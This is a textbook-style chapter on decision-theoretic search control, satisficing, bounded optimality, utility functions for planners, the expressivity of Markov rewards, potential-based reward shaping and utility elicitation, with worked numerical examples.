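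*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that searching wherever the program is most uncertain can be a very poor choice. Suppose a program has to guess the answers to two yes-or-no questions and can look up only one. The first answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and a wrong guess incurs a loss of 0.01. The second is yes with probability 0.1, and a wrong guess incurs a loss of 1. Looking up the first provides more information (1 bit, against 0.47), but it reduces the expected loss by only 0.005, while looking up the second reduces it by 0.1. Lowering the loss on the first question can make this mismatch arbitrarily large. The amount of information does, however, limit how much a computation can help. If no mistake can incur a loss greater than L, a computation that provides I nats of information about everything the loss depends on can reduce the expected loss by at most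 L√(I/2).

### Looking one step ahead

The formula above values a computation as if the program will act immediately afterwards. A computation's full value also includes the value of any later computations it makes worthwhile, but calculating that is usually at least as hard as solving the original problem. Russell and Wefald therefore made the *single-step assumption*, which treats each computation as the last. They also assumed *subtree independence*, roughly, that a computation changes the estimate of only one of the available actions.

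With both assumptions, the gain from searching below a move other than the current best is

∫ p(x)(x − α) dx, taken over all x above α,

where α is the estimate for the current best move and p is the probability density of the other move's new estimate. For move B, this is 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.6) = 0.05. Searching below the current best move helps if its estimate might fall below that of the second best.

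Both assumptions can fail. If two moves lead to the same position, searching that position changes both estimates. The single-step assumption fails when the program needs more than one search to change its choice. Suppose that A is worth 0.6 and B's estimate is 0.5, as before, but each search raises or lowers B's estimate by 0.1 with equal probability and reduces utility by 0.01. After one search, B's estimate is 0.4 or 0.6. Neither exceeds A's value, so a program that looks one step ahead stops without searching. But if the first search raises the estimate to 0.6, a second changes it to 0.5 or 0.7 and gains 0.05 on average, before subtracting the 0.01. Searching once, and again only after a rise, therefore has an expected net gain of 0.5 × (0.05 − 0.01) − 0.01 = 0.01.

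In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) prove that whenever looking one step ahead favours another computation, the optimal policy also computes. A program that uses the single-step assumption may therefore stop too early but never too late.

The assumption also gives a new reason for using weighted A\*. Suppose a route planner has found a 50-minute route and has time for a little more search. Tuisov treats expanding a state n as if it revealed Xₙ, the travel time of the best route through n. The value of the expansion is then the expected amount by which Xₙ falls below 50. If Xₙ equals g(n) + wh(n) plus an error with the same distribution at every state, the best state to expand is the one with the lowest g + wh, which is the one weighted A\* chooses. For example, if the error is equally likely to be plus or minus 10 minutes, expanding a state that scores 45 is worth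 7.5 minutes and expanding one that scores 48 is worth 6. The weight w corrects the heuristic, so if h is typically 20 per cent too low, w should be 1.25.

The result is only approximate, because a single expansion rarely reveals the cost of a whole route and some expansions take longer than others. It also doesn't apply to a program that has to prove its route has the lowest cost, as A\* does with an admissible heuristic.

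### Results in Othello

Russell and Wefald built these ideas into MGSS\*, a program for the board game Othello. It repeatedly expands the position with the highest estimated value of computation and uses quick tests, similar to alpha–beta pruning, to skip positions that can't affect the choice of move. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) report that MGSS\* clearly beat an alpha–beta program with the same evaluation function while expanding far fewer positions. They also show that the single-step assumption does not hold in general.

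MGSS\* generated all of a position's successors at once. *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 2013) describes MGSS2, a later algorithm that can stop after generating any of them. It therefore has to estimate a position's value after seeing only some of the opponent's replies. If nine replies remain, and each has a 10 per cent chance of scoring below the lowest one so far, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one of them will. The position is therefore probably worse than it looks, and the program can calculate by how much.

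Against a two-ply alpha–beta search, MGSS2 drew 8–8 while examining about a fifth as many positions (9,280 against 44,866). Against a six-ply search, it won 6–2 and examined about a sixtieth as many (76,371 against 4.6 million). Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger, but the difference in positions is too large to be due to chance. However, these figures leave out the time MGSS2 spent deciding which positions to examine. The Chessprogramming wiki mentions MGSS\* as an alternative but says that alpha–beta and its variants still dominate Othello programs.

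### Heuristic values as evidence

To calculate the value of a computation, a program needs probabilities for the computation's possible results, but an ordinary heuristic supplies a single number. In *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (2013, first written in the late 1980s), Hansson and Mayer complain that most programs take this number at face value, and they propose treating it as evidence about the true outcome.

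Suppose that among solved puzzle positions with h = 10, half were 10 moves from the goal and half were 20, while those with h = 12 were all 14 moves away. A program that chooses the position with the lower h will pick the first kind, but one that minimises expected moves will pick the second, which averages 14 moves rather than 15.

Search then adds evidence, because the true distances of neighbouring positions constrain one another. If distance is counted in moves and every move can be undone, the true distances of neighbouring positions differ by at most 1. So if a neighbour of the h = 10 position turns out to be at least 15 moves from the goal, the position itself must be 20 moves away, not 10. Hansson and Mayer were developing a system to exploit such constraints.

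This approach needs a sample of solved problems, similar to the new ones, with the heuristic value and the true distance recorded for each position. The data are therefore easiest to collect for problems that are easy to solve, where they are least useful. MGSS\* used statistics that were easier to obtain, comparing the score of the best successor with the score of the position, which a program can measure without finishing a game. But such statistics predict only the score the evaluation function will give after more search, so they can't reveal an error that the function makes at every depth.

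Hansson and Mayer also tested a simpler use of decision theory, in which a program chooses how far ahead to search. The user's utility function covered solution length, memory and time, and gave about the same utility to a 20-move solution found in 8 minutes as to a 93-move solution found in 4. For each Eight Puzzle, the program predicted the results of different search depths and picked the depth with the highest expected utility. Over 1,000 puzzles at each level of difficulty, its choice was the best one 88.3 per cent of the time, and even its worst choices lost less than 0.1 per cent of the attainable utility. This is a good result, but such small losses suggest that the neighbouring depths were almost equally good and that the test was forgiving.

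### Choosing simulations

Monte Carlo tree search also has to decide what to compute each time it picks a move to simulate. Its usual rule, UCT, comes from work on *bandit problems*, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and keeps the winnings. Hay and colleagues argue that this is the wrong model because trying a bad slot machine costs the gambler money, while simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A bandit rule therefore avoids weak-looking moves too much, and it doesn't specify when to stop.

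They replace it with a *selection problem*, in which only the final choice earns a reward and every simulation has a cost c. The optimal policy runs at most V/c simulations on average, where V is the value of learning every action's utility exactly. In the first example V was 0.05, so at a cost of 0.01 the program should run at most five simulations on average, though it may sometimes run more. Suppose a move wins either one third or two thirds of its simulations and the alternative wins half. Whenever the move has as many wins as losses, the program has the same beliefs it started with, so no fixed number of simulations guarantees that it will have stopped.

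Their next result rules out the simplest kind of solution. In many bandit problems, the gambler can score each machine from its own record alone and play the one with the highest score. No such score works in general for selection. Suppose action 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and action 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with both values equally likely in each case, and learning either action's value subtracts 0.2 from the program's final utility. With only these two actions and nothing learned, the program would choose action 2, which averages 1. Before the subtraction, learning about action 1 gains 0.25, and learning about action 2 gains nothing, because even at 0.25 it beats action 1's average of 0. Now add a third action known to be worth exactly 1. Learning about action 1 still gains 0.25, but learning about action 2 now gains 0.375, because the program can choose the third action if action 2 turns out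 to be worth 0.25.

Hay and colleagues propose the *blinkered policy* as a practical compromise. It considers any number of computations, but only about one action at a time. It would find the two-step plan for move B that the one-step rule missed. In tests with 25 actions, it clearly beat the other rules. The one-step rule soon got stuck because no single simulation could change its choice.

They also tested a related rule on a 9-by-9 Go board, using the program Pachi. Go has no obvious prior probability distribution, so they used upper bounds on the value of further simulations. The rule chose simulations only for the first move and left the rest of the tree to UCT. When no simulation seemed valuable enough to run, the program moved and saved the unused simulations for later turns. With 10,000 simulations a move, it won 64 per cent of 1,000 games against the same engine with plain UCT.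 Its advantage was smaller when the number of simulations allowed was much lower or higher. They set the threshold for stopping using calibration games against the same opponent, so the 64 per cent may somewhat overstate the rule's advantage.

### Accepting what is good enough

Herbert Simon proposed a simpler stopping rule in the 1950s. An agent that *satisfices* sets an aspiration level and takes the first option that reaches it. In some problems, an agent that stops when the expected gain from further computation no longer exceeds the utility it uses up will follow the same rule. Suppose the agent can examine options one at a time, each with a utility equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and each examination reduces its utility by 0.02. If its best option so far is worth a, examining another gains (1 − a)²/2 on average, before subtracting the 0.02. This gain equals 0.02 when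 a is 0.8, so the agent should stop at the first option worth at least 0.8, which takes five examinations on average.

Here the aspiration level follows from the cost of searching and the distribution of options. An agent that doesn't know the distribution has to guess the level or adjust it as it searches. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian credit Simon's work with describing how real people and firms behave, but say it did not produce a general account of how to design a limited agent.

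Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, make the rule probabilistic. Their agent draws options at random, favouring those that prior knowledge suggests are good, and accepts an option of utility U with probability exp(α(U − U\*)), where U\* is the highest possible utility and α measures how rational the agent is. At α = 0 the agent accepts the first option it draws, and as α grows it accepts only options close to the best.

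In one of their simulations, a million options have utilities equal to the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. The formula implies that an agent with α = 10 examines about 19 options and gets an average utility of 0.89. With α = 100, it examines about 199 and gets 0.99. With a billion options, these figures would be almost the same. The agent can also examine many options at once, because it can judge whether one is good enough without seeing the others.

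But a fixed aspiration level of 0.8 would give an average utility of 0.90 on the same options after about nine or ten draws, half as many as the probabilistic rule needs. So the number of options examined can't justify the probabilistic rule. Ortega and colleagues instead measure an agent's limits by how much information it can use to connect utilities with choices. Their theory also doesn't determine α, whereas the value of computation determines the stopping point from how much utility is lost by waiting.

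### The cost of deciding what to compute

All methods that calculate a value of computation are open to the objection that the calculation takes time too, so the agent should first decide whether it is worth doing, and before that whether making that decision is worth the time, and so on. Ignoring this overhead isn't safe, because choosing the best computations is often harder than choosing the action.

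Hansson and Mayer give a sharper version. If search time counts against a solution, a program that guarantees the best solution can generate only the states on the path it returns, since finding the same path with less search would have been better. But a program that generates only those states can't rule out a shorter path, so it can't give the guarantee.

Russell and Subramanian reply that we should compare whole programs instead of individual decisions. Let M be a machine, E a set of environments with a probability for each, and V(l, M, E) the expected utility when program l runs on M in those environments. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program that fits on M has a higher V. Such a program always exists, because a machine with finite memory can hold only finitely many programs.

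This ends the regress, because the program doesn't have to justify its own methods while it runs. If it spends a tenth of its time choosing computations, V includes both the time lost and any benefit gained. It also avoids Hansson and Mayer's paradox, because a bounded-optimal program may search too much on one problem and too little on another, provided that no other program does better on average. The difficult work of finding the program falls to the designer. Russell and Subramanian say they are not yet ready to name the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer.

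They do find provably best programs for much simpler agents. Suppose an agent has three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If it has exactly 8 seconds, it should run the 7-second procedure. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, that procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3 and is worth only 0.21 on average. The 5-second procedure finishes with probability 0.5 and is worth 0.25, which is the best the agent can do.

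A designer who doesn't know when deadlines will fall can still build an agent that is close to optimal. The agent runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, keeping the best result. For any deadline t longer than a second, one of these time limits is at least t but less than 2t, and the agent finishes that program's run and all the earlier ones in less than 4t. On a machine four times as fast, the agent therefore does at least as well as a program designed for that deadline does on the original machine.

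Russell and Subramanian applied this to a simulated mail sorter, which has to read each address before the next letter arrives, at an unpredictable time. On the faster machine, the sorter handled more letters, and more accurately, than programs designed for each arrival rate did on the original machine. The best program depends on how bad a misrouted letter is compared with a rejected letter or a jam, which the designer still has to decide.

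## Turning goals and costs into a utility function

The designer of the mail sorter had to decide how much worse a jam was than a misrouted letter. Most people who set up a planning program never write down such numbers. They give the program a goal or a path cost, and its choices between risky plans then reflect preferences that may not be theirs.

### What a bare goal implies

When a planner can't be sure of success, it can choose the plan most likely to reach the goal. Haddawy and Hanks (1998), in *Utility Models for Goal-Directed, Decision-Theoretic Planners*, show that this rule always agrees with maximising expected utility only if every outcome in which the goal holds at the end has the same high utility and every other outcome has the same low utility.

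Maximising the probability of reaching a goal is equivalent to maximising expected utility only if all successes have one utility and all failures have another, lower one. If these utilities are 1 and 0, a plan's expected utility is its probability of success. Suppose instead that a traveller wants to reach Rome, and that arriving with her luggage is worth 1, arriving without it 0.5, and not arriving 0. One plan gets her there with probability 0.9 but always loses the luggage, so its expected utility is 0.45. Another gets her there with probability 0.8 and never loses it, so its expected utility is 0.8. A planner that maximises the probability of reaching Rome picks the first plan, even though the second has higher expected utility. The same conflict can arise whenever two successes, or two failures, differ in utility. If the difference is small, the plans' probabilities of success must be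 closer together for the conflict to arise.

A bare goal therefore suits the driver who cared only about catching a flight, but few other people. It doesn't distinguish between successes with different costs, or between a near miss and a disaster. A bare goal was still the standard definition of success in the 1990s. Haddawy and Hanks found that 55 of the 67 papers with planning algorithms in the proceedings of three planning conferences defined success this way.

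Goals are appealing because they help the planner find a plan. If the goal is to have a block on the table, the planner can look for actions that put blocks on tables. A utility function that only returns a number for a finished plan provides no such guidance, so the planner can do little except generate complete plans and compare them.

### Deadlines, partial success and resources

Haddawy and Hanks looked for utility functions that express more than a bare goal but still show the planner what to aim for. In the simplest version of their model, the utility of an outcome is a weighted sum, with one term for each goal and one for resources such as fuel. The next section covers the conditions under which a weighted sum is appropriate.

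The term for a goal with a deadline is itself a sum over time,

U_G = Σ k_t · u(a_t),

where a_t is the amount achieved at time t, u is the value of that amount, and the weights k_t fall as the delay grows. In their example, a truck has to deliver four tons of tomatoes within 240 minutes, and deliveries after 280 minutes are worthless. They number the minutes from the deadline t = 1 to 40, counting anything earlier as t = 1. With the weights and values they obtain from an imaginary user, a ton delivered in minute t is worth (41 − t)/82. That is about 0.49 at the deadline and half as much twenty minutes later, so this user would accept one ton on time in place of two tons twenty minutes late.

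Now compare two plans that each deliver only two tons:

| Plan | Possible results | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5: both tons in minute 1; 0.5: one ton in minute 1 and one in minute 2 | 0.970 |
| Second | 0.4: both tons in minute 1; 0.6: both tons in minute 2 | 0.961 |

The first plan is slightly better because more of its tomatoes arrive at the deadline. A planner given only the goal of four tons by the deadline would treat both plans as certain failures and have no reason to prefer either.

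The full utility function adds 0.02 times a fuel score that runs from 0 to 1. Delivering two tons one minute later loses 2/82, or about 0.024, which is more than the 0.02 that fuel can add at most. This implies that the user would burn any amount of fuel to save one minute on a late two-ton load. If that seems wrong, the weight on fuel is too low, which is easy to miss without working out a trade-off like this.

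For a goal made of facts, the user lists the degrees of success in order. If the goal is to have block B on a red block, having it on a block of another colour might be worth 0.7. Having a truck loaded and fuelled by 7 a.m. has to be a single goal with two parts, because two separate terms in the sum would reward a loaded truck without fuel, which is useless.

When the goal is a target quantity, adding up separate values for each hour's deliveries can give the wrong utility. Suppose the user wants 100 tons and has no use for more. A delivery at 7 p.m. is valuable if little has arrived so far, but worthless if 100 tons are already there. Haddawy and Hanks therefore count only the tons that don't take the total above 100.

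Planners can use this structure to discard plans before finishing them. PYRRHUS, which Mike Williamson and Hanks built for problems without uncertainty, calculates the highest utility that any completion of a partial plan could have. PYRRHUS discards the partial plan if it has already found a complete plan with higher utility. This upper bound works like an admissible heuristic, with utilities in place of costs.

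On 13 cargo problems, search rules written for bare goals also helped PYRRHUS find the best plan faster, because they quickly led it to a good plan to compare the rest against. Finding the best plan was easier than finding any plan that reached the bare goal when the deadline was too early for any plan to meet. It was harder when the deadline was late, probably because many plans then tied on delivery and differed only in their costs. A second planner, DRIPS, handles uncertainty by grouping similar actions, such as taking either of two roads, and calculating a range of expected utilities for the whole group. In the tomato problem, it had to evaluate 12 of the 41 possible plans.

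### Goals as preferences with all else equal

People also use "goal" in a looser sense. Someone whose goal is to keep dry prefers being dry to being wet, but wouldn't miss his daughter's wedding to avoid the rain. *Preferential Semantics for Goals* (Wellman and Doyle, 1991) defines a condition as a goal in this sense if, whenever two outcomes differ only in whether the condition holds, the outcome in which it holds is at least as good.

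Whether a condition is a goal depends on how we describe outcomes. In one of Wellman and Doyle's examples, an outcome records whether a man is wearing a raincoat, whether he is out in the rain, and whether his dog is free of fleas. Staying out of the rain and having a flealess dog are goals, but wearing a raincoat isn't, because he prefers to wear one only when he is out in the rain.

We can also describe the same outcomes by whether he is wearing a raincoat, whether he is out of the rain with one on, whether he is out of the rain without one, and whether the dog has fleas. If he is out of the rain, putting on the raincoat changes the second and third facts as well as the first, so all else is not equal. All else can be equal only when he is in the rain, where he prefers to wear the raincoat. Wearing a raincoat is therefore a goal under this description, although his preferences have not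 changed.

To repair the goal, Wellman and Doyle suggest making it conditional, so that it applies only in the rain, or building the condition into it, as in "I am out of the rain or wearing a raincoat". They also suggest looking for a more basic goal, such as being dry, that explains the preference for the raincoat.

Achieving a goal of this kind can lower expected utility, because all else is rarely equal. Suppose that catching a flight adds 100 to a driver's utility and that driving faster raises the chance of catching it from 0.8 to 0.9, an expected gain of 10. If driving faster also adds 0.002 to the chance of a crash that would lower utility by 10,000, the expected loss is 20. The driver should therefore drive slowly, despite preferring to catch the flight when all else is equal.

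Wellman and Doyle also prove that, under this definition, the parts of a goal need not be goals themselves. A family may want to sell their house and buy another without wanting to sell the house on its own. This casts doubt on the common planning technique of splitting a two-part goal into two goals and pursuing each separately. A set of goals also can't settle a conflict between two of them, because it ranks one outcome above another only if the first achieves every goal that the second does and everything else is the same.

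### What a sum of costs implies

A path cost ranks every route, including those that reach the same goal. When each route's cost is certain, only the ranking affects the choice. Wellman and Doyle (1992), in *Modular Utility Representation for Decision-Theoretic Planning*, note that any increasing function of a utility function then leads to the same choices. For example, a driver will take the same road whether they minimise the number of minutes, its square, or 2 raised to that number.

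When travel times are uncertain, however, only changes of scale and zero point preserve every choice. A planner that minimises expected total cost is *risk neutral*. It treats each extra minute as equally bad, so it is indifferent between a certain 30 minutes and an even chance of 10 or 50.

One way to represent a more cautious driver is with an exponential utility function, such as

u(C) = −2^(C/10),

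where C is the total time in minutes. Each extra ten minutes then doubles the loss. In the earlier choice between a certain 30-minute route and one that takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 otherwise, the certain route has a utility of −8. The uncertain one has an expected utility of −(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 64) = −16, the same as a certain 40 minutes, although it takes only 28 on average.

Exponential utilities keep planning tractable because 2^((c + R)/10) equals 2^(c/10) · 2^(R/10), where c is the time already spent and R the time remaining. The time already spent multiplies the expected loss of every option by the same number, so it can't change which option is best. If W(n) is the lowest expected value of 2^(R/10) that the driver can achieve from state n, then W is 1 at the goal and elsewhere

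W(n) = min over actions a of [ 2^(c(n, a)/10) · Σ p(n′ | n, a) · W(n′) ].

This has the same form as the recursion for h\*, with multiplication in place of addition and an average over the possible next states. Howard and James Matheson developed the theory in *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (1972).

With most other utility functions, the planner must track the time already spent. For the driver whose flight closes after 45 minutes, the certain route is better at the start. But if the driver has already spent 20 minutes reaching the same junction, the certain route will be too late, while the uncertain one still arrives in time with probability 0.8. Among continuous utility functions that always fall as the cost rises, only linear and exponential ones never produce such reversals.

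An exponential utility can also be more cautious than anyone intends. Suppose a gate jams, and each attempt to open it takes ten minutes and works half the time. The expected delay is only 20 minutes. But if the loss doubles with every ten minutes of delay, the driver needs exactly k attempts with probability 1/2^k and then has a loss of 2^k. Each value of k therefore adds 1 to the expected loss, which is infinite. A driver with this utility function would accept a detour of any known length to avoid the gate.

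### What step-by-step rewards can express

A program that learns by trial and error usually receives its objective as a *reward*, a number for each step, and tries to maximise the expected total. Often a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step of delay. A reward is *Markov* if it depends only on the latest step's state, action and next state. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising an expected total of rewards.

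*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) treats the hypothesis as a mathematical question. It considers three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of the histories that policies produce. For each kind, the paper proves that there are some tasks that no Markov reward captures.

A simple case comes from *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), here with lamps in place of abstract actions. A robot moves back and forth between two rooms, and in each it switches on either a red or a blue lamp. The owner wants the colours to differ and doesn't mind which room gets which. Since the robot's movements don't depend on its choices, the total reward of a policy is f(x) + g(y), where x is the colour in the first room and y the colour in the second. Whatever f and g are,

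V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue),

because both sides contain the same four terms. So the two policies with different colours can't both score higher than the two with matching colours.

By the same equation, if a reward makes any three of these policies tie for best, the fourth must tie with them. Abel and colleagues give an example of this kind, and note that the difficulty disappears if acceptable policies may have unequal values. For example, if red earns 1 and blue earns 0 in each room, choosing blue in both rooms scores lower than the other three policies. They also give polynomial-time algorithms that, for a particular environment and task, either find a suitable reward or report that none exists.

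The lamp problem goes away if the state records the colour the robot chose in the previous room, because the reward can then depend on both colours. Similarly, the reward can depend on a deadline if the state includes a clock. But adding memory can make planning much slower. A map with 1,000 junctions and a clock that counts to 60 minutes has 60,000 states, and Haddawy and Hanks warn of this kind of explosion in the number of states for deadlines and target quantities.

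Another option is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a reward with several components that characterises it. In the lamp example, one component could count red lamps and another blue lamps, with a minimum for each. *Temporal logic*, which describes acceptable histories with formulas, can also express the lamp task, but it can't express some orderings that ordinary rewards can.

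Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between lotteries over whole histories. If these satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u over histories, and the reward for a step can simply be the change in utility that the step brings:

r = u(history after the step) − u(history before it).

Over a whole history, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the final utility minus the utility of the empty history. But calculating this reward may require remembering everything that has happened.

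For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Together, the five axioms hold exactly when there is a utility function with

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h),

where t is a first step, h is the history that follows, and γ(t) is between 0 and 1. The first step can therefore reduce the difference in utility between two continuations, or remove it, but can't reverse their order. The lamp owner violates the axiom because he prefers blue after red and red after blue. The driver with the flight violates it too, because 20 minutes of driving reverses the preference between the two routes. The cautious exponential driver's preferences never reverse, but they would require a γ above 1, because each extra minute increases the difference between the options, so the theorem excludes them as well.

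*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes a claim by Silver and colleagues that a single reward can represent trade-offs between objectives and attitudes to risk. Whether it can represent attitudes to risk depends on whether the state includes the cost so far. If it does, a program can receive u(C) as a single reward at the end, for any utility function u. But the charity director who couldn't rank literacy against longer lives has no single reward function to give to a program, even if the state includes every past outcome. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis means rejecting such incomparable goals.

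### Adding a heuristic to the reward

A learning program that is rewarded only at the goal has little guidance at first. Designers often add bonuses for progress, which is called *reward shaping*, but the bonuses can change which policy is best. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported on a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but didn't penalise it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Suppose that each step costs 1 and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3. One step forward and one step back then gain 3 − 2 = 1, so a program that keeps repeating them can collect more than any reward at the goal.

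Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer chooses any function Φ that assigns a number, called a *potential*, to each state. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Consider any history that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. Its total discounted bonus is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

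Each γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes* to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks to zero as the history continues. If γ is 1 and every history ends in a state with potential 0, the first term is zero at the end. In both cases the total bonus is −Φ(s₀), whatever the program did. Since this holds for every history, it also holds on average, so every policy's value from s₀ changes by the same amount:

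V′(s₀) = V(s₀) − Φ(s₀).

The best policy therefore stays the best, and the ranking of the others and the differences in value between them don't change. In the bicycle example, if a step forward raises the potential by 3, the step back lowers it by 3, so the bonuses cancel.

Without discounting, the condition on final states is necessary. Suppose one exit from a maze has a reward of 5 and another has a reward of 4, and a designer gives the first exit a potential of 0 and the second a potential of 2. Before subtracting Φ(s₀), the totals are then 5 for the first exit and 6 for the second, so the program will choose the second.

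Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of bonus is always safe, unless the designer knows more about the problem. Without discounting, if a bonus isn't a difference of potentials, there are two routes between the same two states with different total bonuses, say 3 and 1. If the second route is truly better by 1, the bonuses make the first look better by 1.

The ideal potential is V\*, the value of each state under the best policy. All the shaped values are then zero, and the program can find the best action by looking one step ahead. Designers don't know V\* in advance, so they estimate it with a heuristic evaluation function. In slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) describes a test on a grid where each step costs 1 and a move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8. The potential was minus the Manhattan distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 to allow for failed moves.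 In another test, the program had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential depended on how many it had collected. Ng and colleagues report that such potentials can speed up learning substantially.

Some learning programs store an estimated value for each action in each state. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that such a program makes the same updates whether it receives these bonuses or starts with the potentials already added to its estimates. The bonuses therefore act as a first guess about the values and don't change the program's objective.

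### A\* as uniform-cost search

The same cancellation explains how A\* uses its heuristic. If rewards are minus the step costs, γ is 1 and the potential is −h, then each step from n to n′ has the adjusted cost

c′(n, n′) = c(n, n′) + h(n′) − h(n).

Along any path from the start S to a state n, the adjusted costs add up to g(n) + h(n) − h(S), which is A\*'s score f(n) minus a constant. Uniform-cost search on the adjusted costs therefore expands states in the same order as A\* on the original ones, provided that both break ties in the same way. Because h is 0 at the goal, the adjustment lowers the cost of every complete path by the same amount, h(S), so the lowest-cost path stays the same.

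In the four-state graph from the section on best-first search, with h(S) = 7, h(A) = 6, h(B) = 4 and h(G) = 0, the costs become:

| Step | Original cost | Adjusted cost |
|---|---|---|
| S–A | 1 | 1 + 6 − 7 = 0 |
| S–B | 4 | 4 + 4 − 7 = 1 |
| A–B | 2 | 2 + 4 − 6 = 0 |
| B–G | 5 | 5 + 0 − 4 = 1 |
| A–G | 12 | 12 + 0 − 6 = 6 |

The three complete paths, which cost 8, 9 and 13, now cost 1, 2 and 6. With the perfect heuristic, every step on the cheapest path would have an adjusted cost of 0, and the search could follow the zeros to the goal.

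A heuristic is consistent exactly when it is zero at goals and no step has a negative adjusted cost. Uniform-cost search needs nonnegative step costs to avoid reopening states. Admissibility is a weaker condition that allows individual steps to have negative adjusted costs, but not the total from any state to a goal. This is because the adjusted cost of the cheapest path from n to a goal is h\*(n) − h(n), which is never negative when h is admissible.

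A heuristic that overestimates doesn't change which path costs least, as long as it is zero at goals. If we double the estimates in the table, the complete paths cost −6, −5 and −1, in the same order as before. But the search reaches G by the path that costs −5 and stops there, because A's score is −1, which doesn't include the −5 for the rest of the path through A. So weighted A\* can return a worse path even though its adjusted costs rank all the complete paths correctly.

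### When the world model changes

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, so it depends on a list of what can happen. The easiest way to change that list is to add a detail to the outcomes. Loui (1989), in *Defeasible Decisions*, considers whether to rent an Alfa for a work trip, with a 0.4 chance that his department will pay. If he considers only the expense and the pleasure of driving it, the Alfa is worth 10 if the department pays and −1 if it doesn't. Its expected utility is 3.4, which is higher than the 2 he assigns to an economy car. If he also considers how his chairman will react, the Alfa's values fall to 8 and −4, its expected utility falls to 0.8, and he should rent the economy car. Loui treats the first calculation as a provisional argument that the second one defeats because it takes more into account.

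Applying an existing utility function to a new model is harder when the new model doesn't include the old outcomes. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one while its utility function still refers to the states of the old one. The agent can predict the results of its actions more accurately, but it can't rank those results until something connects the new states with the old utilities.

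De Blanc proposes looking for a probabilistic translation between the two sets of states under which both models predict changes as similarly as possible. If φ(o | s) is the probability that the translation matches new state s with old state o, the new utility is

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) · U_old(o).

Suppose a courier robot's old model had two places, an office worth 1 and a store room worth 0, and a better map adds a lobby between them. If the closest match treats the lobby as equally likely to be either room, the lobby gets a utility of 0.5. The robot would assign some value to leaving a parcel there, although its owner may see none. Matching predictions keeps the new model's behaviour close to the old one's, but the owner may value the office for reasons unrelated to how the robot moves around.

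If the map is also symmetrical, a translation that swaps the office and the store room predicts the robot's movements equally well, but gives the store room a utility of 1. To tell the two rooms apart, the robot needs further information that both models include, such as the sign on the office door.

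## Obtaining a utility function from people

The proof of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem contains a method for finding a person's utility function by asking the person about each outcome in turn. Finding a utility function by asking questions is called *elicitation*.

### The standard gamble

In a *standard gamble*, the person chooses between an outcome x for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. If the best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, and the person is indifferent between the two options, then u(x) = p. *Using Surveys to Calculate Disability-Adjusted Life-Years* gives a medical example, in which respondents compare staying in ill health with a gamble between full health and death. Someone who is indifferent when the chance of full health is 0.8 gives ill health a utility of 0.8.

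Few people can name such a probability directly, so an analyst can narrow it down with yes-or-no questions. Consider the driver choosing between route X, which always takes 30 minutes, and route Y, which takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 60 otherwise. Suppose he prefers a certain 30 minutes to a 0.7 chance of the 20-minute trip, but prefers a 0.9 chance of that trip to the certain 30 minutes. Then u(30) is between 0.7 and 0.9. Asking him about a 0.8 chance settles the choice of route but doesn't give the exact utility.

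The method becomes impractical when there are many outcomes. *Utilities as Random Variables* (Chajewska and Koller 2013, first published in 2000) describes decisions about prenatal testing. Each outcome records which of two tests the woman had, if any, whether the fetus has Down's syndrome, whether and how she loses the pregnancy, what she knows about the fetus, and whether she has a successful pregnancy later. These details give 108 possible outcomes, or 66 after simplification. Interviewers got through about ten outcomes an hour, so even the shorter list would take more than six hours. Practitioners also told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions, as people tire.

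Other problems are far larger. *Modeling challenges with influence diagrams* (Bielza, Gómez and Shenoy, 2010) mentions a model for treating jaundice in newborn babies. The model's utility function has 5,400 parameters, and comparing every pair of them would take 14,577,300 questions.

### Utility functions with several attributes

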